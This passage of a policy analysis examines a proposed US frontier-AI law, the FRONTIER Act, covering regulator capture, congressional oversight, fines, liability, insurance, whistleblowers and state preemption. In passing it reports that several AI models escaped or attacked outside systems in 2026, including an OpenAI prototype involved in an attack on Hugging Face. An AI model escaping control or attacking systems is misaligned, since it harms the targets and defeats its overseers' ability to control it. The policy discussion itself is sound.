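To avoid capture by AI companies, the agency should not depend on them for money, information or its staff's future jobs. Formula funding, government laboratories and higher pay would all help. Congress could also ban senior officials from working for a large developer for two years after they leave. A longer ban would make officials less tempted to please a future employer, but it would also discourage experts the agency needs from joining, since many will come from those companies and want to go back.

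Better pay and a ban on changing jobs would do little to prevent misuse, because an honest expert can still receive an improper order from the White House. The useful remedies are written criteria, hearings and early access to a court. Congress could also require every final emergency order to state whether competing models had the same dangerous ability and, if so, why the order did not cover them. That requirement would have been useful in the Fable 5 dispute.

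Protecting a regulator from company influence can conflict with protecting it from political misuse. Wide powers and secret inspections help a regulator stand up to rich companies, but they also give a hostile president more to misuse. Isolating the agency from the White House makes political orders less likely, but it may leave a small office to face five very powerful companies without White House support. Publishing the agency's reasons helps with both problems, because competitors, journalists and Congress can check them for signs of company or political influence.

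### Congress as overseer

Because the president can now dismiss almost any regulator, Congress has to do more of the checking itself. Its committees are not well organized for this. Reports on emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would go to House Energy and Commerce, Senate Commerce and the two Judiciary committees. They would not go to the House Science Committee, which shares responsibility for the bill and approved the CAISI bill, or to the intelligence committees, even though the reports may have classified sections.

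Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a select committee on AI. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until the new Congress begins in January, and others have objected. A select committee could hire technical staff, follow one subject for years, and bring together members who now see only part of the evidence. The Commerce Committee also handles airlines, telecommunications and fisheries. But existing committees would lose influence, and if the new one could investigate but not write bills, it might only add to the hearings officials have to attend. The 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees.

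A specialized committee can also become too supportive of the technology it oversees. From 1946 to 1977, a single joint committee of Congress oversaw atomic energy. It had expert staff and could write legislation, and it became one of nuclear power's strongest supporters. Congress could reduce this risk by including members of the Judiciary, Intelligence and Commerce committees on such a committee and replacing some of them every few years.

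The existing committees could start before that dispute ends by holding a joint hearing twice a year on the Secretary's emergency-order report, with the regulator's chief scientist and the Government Accountability Office as witnesses. They could also share a small technical staff with security clearances. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and without people who can read a model evaluation, members would have to rely on the regulator or the developers to interpret it.

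## Penalties, lawsuits and liability

Congressional committees and the Government Accountability Office can criticize a developer or its regulator, but they can't fine anyone. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government or a state would have to sue to have a developer fined. A fine punishes a company for breaking a duty, even if nobody got hurt. Victims usually bring damages suits, which make a company pay for harm it has caused.

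A developer that hides the theft of a model's weights could owe a fine for failing to report it, whatever the thief did next. The developer would owe damages only if the thief used the model to hurt someone and the victims could connect their injuries to the developer's conduct.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that the threat of damages works well when a company understands its risks better than the government does, because the company can choose its own precautions. It works badly when the harm could exceed the company's assets or when victims are unlikely to win in court. All three conditions apply to frontier AI, which is a reason to use both liability and regulation.

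### The FRONTIER Act's fines

Under the July U.S. House text, each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation, so the maximum fine grows with time.

| Violation | Maximum per day | Maximum for a year | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to register or pay the registration fee | $10,000 | $3.65 million | US Attorney General or participating states |
| Breaking the duties on frameworks, audits, public reports or incidents | $1 million | $365 million | US Attorney General or participating states |
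| Breaking the main duties on IVO assessments | $1 million | $365 million | US Attorney General or participating states |
| Defying an emergency order | $10 million | $3.65 billion | US Attorney General only |

Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. A single $1 million violation that lasted a year would cost a company of that size at most 0.7 percent of its revenue. Several violations at once could raise the total, but judges may set fines well below the maximum, and the bill gives them no criteria for choosing an amount.

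A company also has to consider whether the government will catch it. Let F be the fine, d the chance that the government discovers the violation and wins its case, and G what the company gains by breaking the rule. For a company that cares only about money, the fine deters if

F × d > G.

If breaking a rule for a year saves a developer $100 million, the maximum fine of $365 million deters only if the chance of getting caught is above 27 percent. At a 10 percent chance, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion. A large fine therefore deters little if no one checks for violations, and better detection can deter as much as a larger fine.

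Daily fines are weakest against short violations with large payoffs. Suppose a developer released a model a month before its required risk report was ready and earned an extra $200 million. Thirty days of fines would cost at most $30 million, so the developer would profit even if the government were certain to catch it. A court could order the developer to comply, but the order might come after the month had ended.

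Congress could instead base the maximum fine on revenue. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with OpenAI's revenue. A percentage would also be fairer to a small frontier developer, because a fine of $1 million a day could bankrupt it within weeks. For short violations, Congress could let courts take away the profit from the violation in addition to imposing a fine.

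The bill reserves prison for people who willfully violate an emergency order or direct someone else to. They could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. The threat of prison could deter executives who would not be deterred by fines their company would pay. Hiding an incident would not be a crime under the bill. A separate federal law punishes people who lie to an agency, but it applies less clearly to a company that stays silent.

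The section on IVOs also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Its list of duties that carry fines includes subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general opt in and imposes no duty on developers. The drafters probably meant subsection (l), which requires developers to keep assessment records for five years. The list also omits the duty to show the Under Secretary unredacted assessments. A court could order a developer to obey both duties, but a developer that had already destroyed the records might owe no fine.

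### State attorneys general as a second enforcer

The US Attorney General works for the president, and courts rarely review a decision not to bring a case. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that such decisions are generally for the executive branch to make. An administration could therefore enforce none of the duties in the FRONTIER Act, even while the Act remains law.

State attorneys general are the bill's main protection against this. Those who opted in would receive incident reports and IVO assessments, and could sue for the same fines and court orders as the federal government, except over emergency orders. They would normally have to notify the US Attorney General before suing, but would not need permission. Most state attorneys general are elected, so some would probably belong to the party that didn't hold the White House.

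Federal officials would still have several ways to block them. States would opt in "pursuant to the regulations" of the Under Secretary, but the bill says only that the Under Secretary "may" write those regulations. If the Under Secretary never did, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in. Congress could solve this by letting a state opt in with a letter that takes effect on delivery.

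If the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, a state's case would pause, and other states could not start new ones against that developer. The state's case would resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. A settlement that the court entered as a final judgment would probably count as such a decision. An Attorney General friendly to a developer could therefore sue, settle for a small sum and end the states' cases.

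The Clean Water Act has a better rule, under which a government lawsuit blocks a private citizen's suit against a polluter only if the government is "diligently" prosecuting its own case. Congress could use the same test in AI law and also give states a right to object to a federal settlement.

State enforcement has problems that some federal control could reduce. The bill does not stop several states from suing over one violation, and an ambitious attorney general might bring a weak case for the publicity. Few state offices have anyone who can evaluate a frontier model. The federal government could correct a bad interpretation just by joining a state's case and appealing the result, which should be enough control without stopping a good case.

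### Negligence and strict liability

The FRONTIER Act would not give victims a new right to sue developers. It would leave generally applicable state law in place, including, most likely, the ordinary law of negligence. To win a negligence case, a victim generally has to prove:

- that the company owed the victim a duty of care;
- that it failed to take reasonable precautions;
- that the failure caused the victim's injury;
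- that the victim suffered a loss the law recognizes.

A developer that left out a $10 million filter would probably be negligent if the filter would have prevented $50 million in expected harm.

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Suppose a model would earn its developer $30 million and cause $50 million in expected harm despite all reasonable precautions. The developer would release the model if it faced only negligence claims, because the victims would bear the loss, but not if it faced strict liability. If users would have gained $100 million from the model, though, strict liability would have kept a useful product off the market.

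The government, rather than victims, would be the first to enforce the duty of care proposed by Senate negotiators. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprinted Reuters report, added that the Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. The reported terms did not define "reasonable" or specify whether victims could sue.

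A duty that officials can check in advance suits catastrophes better than one a court applies afterward, but it depends on an official choosing to check. If the final bill also blocked state negligence claims and the Secretary did not act, there might be nobody left to enforce the duty. The talks have not got far enough to settle this. At the end of September, Ted Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election. Earlier that month, President Trump had suggested that existing law was enough.

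### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, would give victims a federal right to sue. It would treat AI systems as products and allow four kinds of claim against developers: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue. The bill sets no minimum harm, so it would cover the small frauds and injuries that the FRONTIER Act leaves out.

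Only the claim about dangerous defects uses strict liability. Under that claim, a developer would owe damages even if it had "exercised all possible care", but the victim would still have to prove the defect. To prove careless design, the victim would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. With a frontier model, that could mean paying experts to show that different training would have prevented the behavior.

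The AI LEAD Act could make the FRONTIER Act's duties more expensive to ignore. Under it, a court would have to treat a product that broke an applicable safety statute as defective for the risks the statute addressed. Compliance would count in the developer's favor but would not fully protect it from liability. If Congress passed both bills and courts accepted the FRONTIER Act as a product safety statute, a developer that ignored its own safety framework could face a fine and then lawsuits that would be much easier for victims to win.

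The bill is less useful for accidents involving systems a developer hasn't released. Its standard for a product's design applies at the time of "sale or distribution", and OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed the research prototype involved in the July attack on Hugging Face.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* argues that companies rush products to market because other people pay for the damage. It cites chatbots that contributed to teenagers' deaths. The bill prescribes no particular precautions, so developers could change their methods without waiting for Congress.

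Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) raises two more specific problems: a system that keeps learning may have no identifiable defect when it is sold, and the bill would apply to harm from before its enactment if the victim sued afterward. Applying the bill to past harm would compensate victims but deter nothing, because developers can't go back and take precautions.

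The AI LEAD Act gained two more cosponsors in March 2026, but PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists no votes on it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it is enacted first. A separate Senate proposal would allow similar legal claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. A House Democrat's October draft would also make it easier to sue developers.

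### Catastrophes and punitive damages

Lawsuits are a weaker safeguard against catastrophes than against everyday harms, partly because causation is hard to prove. Suppose a terrorist uses two chatbots, several textbooks and a stolen laboratory manual to make a biological weapon. To win a lawsuit against one chatbot's developer, victims would have to show that the attack would probably not have happened, or would have done less harm, without that chatbot's help. The developer would hold many of the relevant records. If the terrorist had used a downloaded open model, there might be no records. The developer could also argue that the terrorist's crime, rather than its product, was the legal cause of the deaths.

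A developer also cannot lose more than it owns, however large the disaster. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some AI disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for.
2. The threat of damages after such a disaster therefore deters too little.
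3. The failures that could cause one will sometimes cause smaller accidents first.
4. A company can pay for those smaller accidents.
5. Courts should therefore add punitive damages to the smaller cases, based on the larger disaster that the company risked.

For example, suppose a flaw has a 0.01 percent chance of causing $5 trillion more damage than the developer could pay, which is an expected loss of $500 million. If the same flaw has a 10 percent chance of causing a $20 million accident, a court hearing the accident case would add $5 billion in punitive damages. The developer would then expect to pay 10 percent of that $5 billion, or $500 million, which equals the expected loss beyond what it could pay.

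Weil would also apply strict liability to the training and deployment of advanced AI, and would let victims get punitive damages without proving malice or recklessness. His proposal rewards developers for reducing catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, without requiring Congress to choose the right precautions.

Current law is a serious obstacle to such an award. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's own damages would satisfy due process, and the award in the example is 250 times those damages. In 2007 it held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. A civil fine for dangerous accidents, set by statute and paid to the government, might avoid these limits on jury awards.

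The calculation also depends on an estimate of how likely a disaster is when none has ever happened. If an expert put the chance at 0.1 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the award would rise from $5 billion to $50 billion. The proposal would not help if the first serious accident were the catastrophe itself. It would also undermine incident reporting, because a company that might owe billions for a near miss would have a strong reason to hide it. Courts could reduce the award for companies that reported promptly, but the reduction would have to be large.

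### Immunity for verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", a term the bill takes from a 2005 law that shields vaccine makers in public health emergencies. Victims would have to show that the IVO acted:

- intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose;
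- knowingly, without legal or factual justification;
- in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was very likely to outweigh the benefit.

Plaintiffs would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They also could not demand the IVO's internal documents, which are the most likely to contain evidence of intent, until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the regulator's guidance could not be held liable. If a model shut down a power grid and caused $5 billion in damage but no injuries, the IVO would owe nothing, even if it had lied in its report.

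IVOs have immunity because one might earn $20 million a year and face claims for trillions of dollars after a disaster, especially if the developer had gone bankrupt. No insurer would cover that liability, and few competent organizations would enter the market. Without a licensed IVO, the assessments would never start.

The drawback is that a careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its license. The bill bans IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but the fines in that section apply only to developers. Congress could let victims sue an IVO for gross negligence (extreme carelessness), up to a limit of perhaps ten times its yearly fee from the developer. Insurers could price a known maximum liability, and the IVO would have a financial reason to be thorough. Congress should also add a fine for false reports, since an honest IVO needs no protection from such a fine.

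### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear example

The July bill does not require developers to carry insurance. The usual model for such a requirement is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended through 2065. The act covers accidents at large nuclear power plants in layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance bought in advance | The plant's private insurers | $500 million per site |
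| Shared payments after an accident | The operators of all large reactors | About $166 million per reactor |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

With roughly 95 reactors, the first two layers provide about $16 billion, which is the limit of the operators' liability. In return, operators give up many legal defenses after a serious accident, so victims generally do not have to prove negligence. No accident has required the shared payments. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

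The shared layer gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants. Frontier developers might likewise watch each other more closely if one company's accident cost all of them money. They would need antitrust protection to do much about any problems they found.

With only five very large developers, each would have to contribute about $3.1 billion, on top of a $500 million policy, to match the nuclear total. Companies of that size could probably afford it. The money would fully cover a disaster near the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold but less than half of one percent of a $5 trillion one. A cap on liability would also remove the financial reason to prevent damage above the cap, so Congress could require insurance without copying the nuclear law's cap.

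Insurers could help by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. But they have few past losses on which to base premiums, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Some insurers are already trying to avoid the risk. Standard policy wording that excludes harm from generative AI became available in the United States in January 2026. Requiring coverage that no insurer would sell would amount to a ban, so Congress would need to start by requiring a modest amount or offer government coverage for the largest losses.

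### Whistleblowers

Fines and lawsuits both depend on someone finding out what happened, and a developer's employees often know first. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused in 2024 to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, though he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

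Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter about the problem. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worried the signers involved legal conduct.

The FRONTIER Act would make more of this conduct illegal, including ignoring a published framework, but its July text dropped the June draft's protection for employees who report such conduct. That protection came from Obernolte's own AI Whistleblower Protection Act, H.R. 3460. That bill, too, will lapse in January unless it becomes law first.

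The wording of any new version would affect which warnings are protected. According to DLA Piper, the June draft protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal law or regulations related to AI. The July bill lets a developer legally reject an IVO's recommendation, so the June wording might not have protected an employee who warned the government about a dangerous rejection. H.R. 3460 also covers a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, which would include such a rejection.

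Employees also struggle to prove why a company fired them. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An AI law could use the test from aviation and securities law, where an employee has to show only that reporting a problem contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

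Congress could also pay whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. On a $365 million fine, that would be $36.5 million to $109.5 million, enough to replace almost anyone's lost equity. But because the FRONTIER Act's fines grow every day, an employee might earn more by waiting to report. Basing the reward on how early the report arrived would remove that incentive.

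## Federal law and the states

California and Illinois already protect some AI company employees who report catastrophic risks, but the FRONTIER Act's July text includes no such protection. A federal statute could also displace state laws like these, which is called preemption. The July bill would preempt much of three states' frontier AI laws, while the two House proposals from November would let states keep stronger rules.

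### How preemption works

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can preempt expressly, with a clause describing the state laws it displaces. Courts can also find implied preemption, which takes two main forms:

- field preemption, where federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves the states no room;
- conflict preemption, where a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

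An express preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 Honda argued that the car should have had an airbag. The Supreme Court held that the federal car safety statute's preemption clause did not cover her lawsuit. The Court still blocked the suit because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint.

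Congress can set a floor or a ceiling for state law. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so an employer in a state with a higher minimum pays the higher one. The Airline Deregulation Act is a ceiling, because it stops states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services even where no federal rule replaces the state one.

### The three state laws

California's governor signed SB 53, the country's first frontier AI safety law, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*). Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6.

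GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S.8828* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* overlap heavily. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from internal use. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about its new models and report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

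| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | Not law |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million revenue last year | Same | Same | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
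| Weight theft or loss of control counts only if someone is hurt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Main maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is stricter than the state laws on most of these points. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody got hurt, the developer would have to report the theft under the federal bill but probably not under any of the state laws. The bill also includes an adequacy assessment and a stop power, which no state has.

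The state laws are stricter about false statements. They prohibit a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, whether in a required report or in an interview. The July bill's ban on developers' false statements about risk covers only knowing inaccuracies in the report that accompanies a new model. The state revenue test also covers some companies that would face only light requirements under the federal test. A developer that earned $600 million a year and spent $200 million a year on AI would count as a large developer in all three states but fall in the lowest federal tier.

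Only SB 53 is in force. Only California's attorney general can sue for its fines, though safety employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger. The attorney general is free to ignore outside complaints, such as The Midas Project's February 2026 accusation against OpenAI. Starting January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized yearly incident totals. Because of the injury condition, the first total could be close to zero even though several models escaped or attacked outside systems in 2026.

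### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that aimed to remove state AI laws without waiting for Congress. It set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws for the task force by March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI.

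The order cannot preempt a state law by itself. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws, so an order can displace a state law only by using a power that comes from one of them. Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI that the president could apply against California. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* concludes that the administration has to rely on implied preemption and on constitutional theories that courts have hardly tested. Creating the task force did not change any company's duties. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, before those duties change, Commerce has to refer a state law, the Justice Department has to sue, and a court has to block the law.

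The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested each federal attempt at preemption since the order, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It is right about a president acting alone, but an agency can preempt state law if Congress has given it the power. In 2004 the federal regulator of national banks used its authority under banking law to exempt them from many state lending laws. The Federal Communications Commission would struggle to find a similar power over AI developers in a statute about communications.

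The administration's best-known court case so far concerns Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state AI law the order named. xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined on April 24. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists xAI's claims as free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that the department's complaint rests on equal protection. None of these claims depends on a federal AI law overriding Colorado's.

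A federal win in Colorado on equal protection would have little effect on the three frontier laws because they do not regulate discrimination. A free speech ruling could affect them more. Manatt expects the task force to examine SB 53 on free speech grounds, and xAI has already appealed its early loss over California's separate law on training data.

The order does not seem to have deterred the states much. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act on December 19, about a week after the order, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois passed the strictest of the three laws the following year.

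### State laws with effects elsewhere

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long read this as an implied limit on the states. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule about training affects customers in Texas. The Supreme Court weakened constitutional objections based on such out-of-state effects in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

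The case concerned a California law that bans the sale of pork if the pigs, or their mothers, lived in very small pens. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farms in other states. Pork producers argued that a state may not pass a law that in practice controls business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected this as a general rule. The Court explained that the main purpose of the Commerce Clause limit is to stop states from favoring their own businesses, and California had treated all farms alike.

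The producers also argued that the law's burden on commerce clearly exceeded its local benefits. They lost that argument 5–4, but the majority disagreed about why, and six justices still accepted that courts may weigh burdens against benefits in some cases.

The three frontier laws look fairly safe under *Ross*. They apply the same duties to developers from any state, and California's law falls most heavily on companies based in California. The burden is mostly paperwork, and the benefit the states claim is protection from mass casualties. A developer would have a better case if two states made incompatible demands, such as one requiring every model to refuse certain questions and another requiring it to answer them. A farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Ohio, but building a separate model for each state could be extremely expensive.

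A state also has little claim to regulate conduct that takes place entirely elsewhere. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. California's SB 53 has no such clause. A Texas developer that used its model only in Texas and sold nothing in California could reasonably object to sending California a summary of the risks.

The Commerce Clause therefore leaves most of the decision to Congress, which can preempt state laws that the courts would uphold.

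### What section 9 would displace

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act prohibits states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risk;
- audits and other checks by outsiders;
- incident reporting.

The July bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for people and companies that use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own purchases. Rep. Trahan's office wrote in its summary of the bill that the preemption clause was aimed at the three state frontier laws. But the bill does not name those laws or define "new", which has at least three possible meanings.

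| Meaning of "new" | Effect on the three state laws |
|---|---|
| Adopted after the federal act | They stay, but the states cannot add duties |
| Missing from the federal act | Matching duties stay; different or extra ones go |
| Any duty specific to AI developers | All their duties in the three areas go |

The first reading is the most natural, since a law that California has enforced since January 2026 would not be new in 2027. But section 9 also bars states from "enforcing" laws, and a developer would argue that this must include existing ones. That argument is only moderately strong, because the word could just as well refer to laws that a state adopts later in defiance of the ban.

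The second reading would let states enforce copies of the federal duties. Congress is usually clearer when it allows this. Its law on medical devices, for example, displaces state requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The third reading fits the sponsors' stated aim but makes the word "new" almost redundant, and courts try to avoid readings that do that. Many judges would also give little weight to a summary from one sponsor's office. California would probably have the better argument, but a developer could litigate the question for years.

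Illinois would be an even harder case because, if Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the state would have adopted its framework and audit duties but developers would not yet owe them. Congress could settle these questions by setting a cutoff date, as it did when it rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016 and let states keep enforcing restrictions from before April 22 of that year. If the sponsors want to override the three state laws, they could name them in the bill.

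Section 9 also has no start date, so it would apply from the day the bill became law. If that day was July 1, 2027, and courts adopted the sponsors' reading, state duties to report incidents would end that day. The Under Secretary would have until December 28 to set up a federal reporting channel, and the federal framework and audit duties would not begin until July 1, 2028. Developers would have fewer legal duties in the first year of the federal law than in the year before it. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying each part of section 9 until the matching federal duty begins.

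The clause also covers more companies than the federal duties do. It protects the developer of any AI model, including a developer whose models are far below the 10²⁶ threshold and who would have no duties under the rest of the bill. If an Under Secretary raised the threshold, the developers released from federal duties would still be protected from state duties. The part on incident reporting isn't limited to catastrophic risk, so it might block a state from making developers of hospital software report dangerous errors. Congress could fix this by limiting section 9 to the developers and duties that the federal act covers.

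In another respect the clause is narrower than it looks, because it covers disclosure, outside checks and reporting but not safety measures themselves. A state could argue that it may still require a working shutdown mechanism, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. A developer would cite *Geier* and argue that such a rule obstructs Congress's plan. State whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they govern how a company treats its employees rather than what it discloses. A state could also still refuse to buy AI from any developer that had not passed an outside audit, because section 9 does not restrict state purchasing.

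### The other preemption clauses

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years and written existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It covered more subjects than section 9 but for less time. Unusually for an expiring law, industry rather than the supporters of regulation would need 60 Senate votes to extend the block, because the states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing. But three years is a long time in AI, and a state that saw a new danger in the first year could not act on it until the fourth.

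The draft that senators were negotiating in September would also have overridden state AI laws, in exchange for a federal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Such a trade has better prospects than preemption alone. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill that offered no federal safeguards in return.

The November proposals would instead let states keep stronger protections. One is from Trahan, who co-wrote section 9, and another is the SAFE AI Act from Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy. Their sponsors still have to define "stronger". For example, a state rule requiring developers to announce every incident publicly within a day would warn people sooner, but it could also expose a flaw before anyone had repaired it, and it would undercut a confidential federal reporting system. A workable clause would keep any state duty that a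 developer can obey along with the federal ones, and let the federal regulator briefly delay a publication that would help attackers.

In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. The Democratic majorities make the House more likely to pass a federal minimum standard, but it would still need votes from some Republican senators and probably the support of President Trump, whose March framework opposed state regulation of AI development. The eventual compromise could well preempt state law on some subjects and leave others to the states.

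### The case for one national rule

Cost is the most familiar argument for a single rule. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as an addition to an emerging patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasizes how closely the three state laws follow one template. The texts of the laws mostly support the second description. A developer that reported every qualifying incident within 72 hours would meet the ordinary deadline in all three states, and one framework could satisfy all three.

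The worry about future laws is more serious. If each state's rules cost a developer a hypothetical $2 million a year, complying in all fifty states would cost $100 million. That would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 20 percent for one that takes in $500 million, which is near the states' threshold. Differing state laws could therefore protect the largest developers from smaller rivals. New York's regulator can already add reporting requirements, so even the present laws may diverge.

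The states have dealt with some of the duplication themselves. California and New York may accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, and New York would then ask only for a copy of each report. Illinois must designate any federal law that meets its conditions, including independent audits, and it treats compliance with that law as compliance with its own. A developer that breaks the federal rule still answers to the state. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty would probably qualify, which might provide much of the saving that supporters expect from section 9 even without that section.

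A second argument is that it is undemocratic for voters in the three states to set policy for people in the other 47. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40 percent of the US AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported, and a developer can hardly give up that much business. California and Illinois accept the case for uniformity within their own borders, since both stop cities from regulating frontier developers separately. But Congress could pass a national rule at any time, and until it does, developers would mostly face no binding rules without the three states' laws.

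The best argument for federal control is expertise. Frontier risks involve biological weapons, foreign espionage and cyberattacks, and federal agencies have the classified information and the testing laboratories. The state laws send reports to emergency managers and, in New York, to the department that supervises banks and insurers. Each additional recipient also gives hackers another place where they could steal a description of an unrepaired flaw. This supports leaving model testing and emergency orders to the federal government. It is a weaker reason to stop a state from enforcing a company's published promises, because that work requires legal expertise more than scientific expertise.

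### The case for overlap

State laws can back up federal regulation. Suppose that in a given year there is a 40 percent chance that the federal regulator is inactive and a 20 percent chance that the regulators in all states with a frontier AI law are inactive. If the two were independent, both would fail only 8 percent of the time. They are not fully independent, since the same lobbying or shortage of experts could affect both. But governors and presidents often come from different parties, so a change of president is unlikely to make every regulator inactive at once.

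States also try out rules that Congress can later use, though so far they have tested drafting more than safety. New York shortened California's 15-day incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours, and Illinois kept the change and added an audit. The July FRONTIER Act has the same 72-hour deadline, an audit provision very close to Illinois's, and a registration section that closely resembles New York's. Because the states had acted first, its drafters could choose from existing texts.

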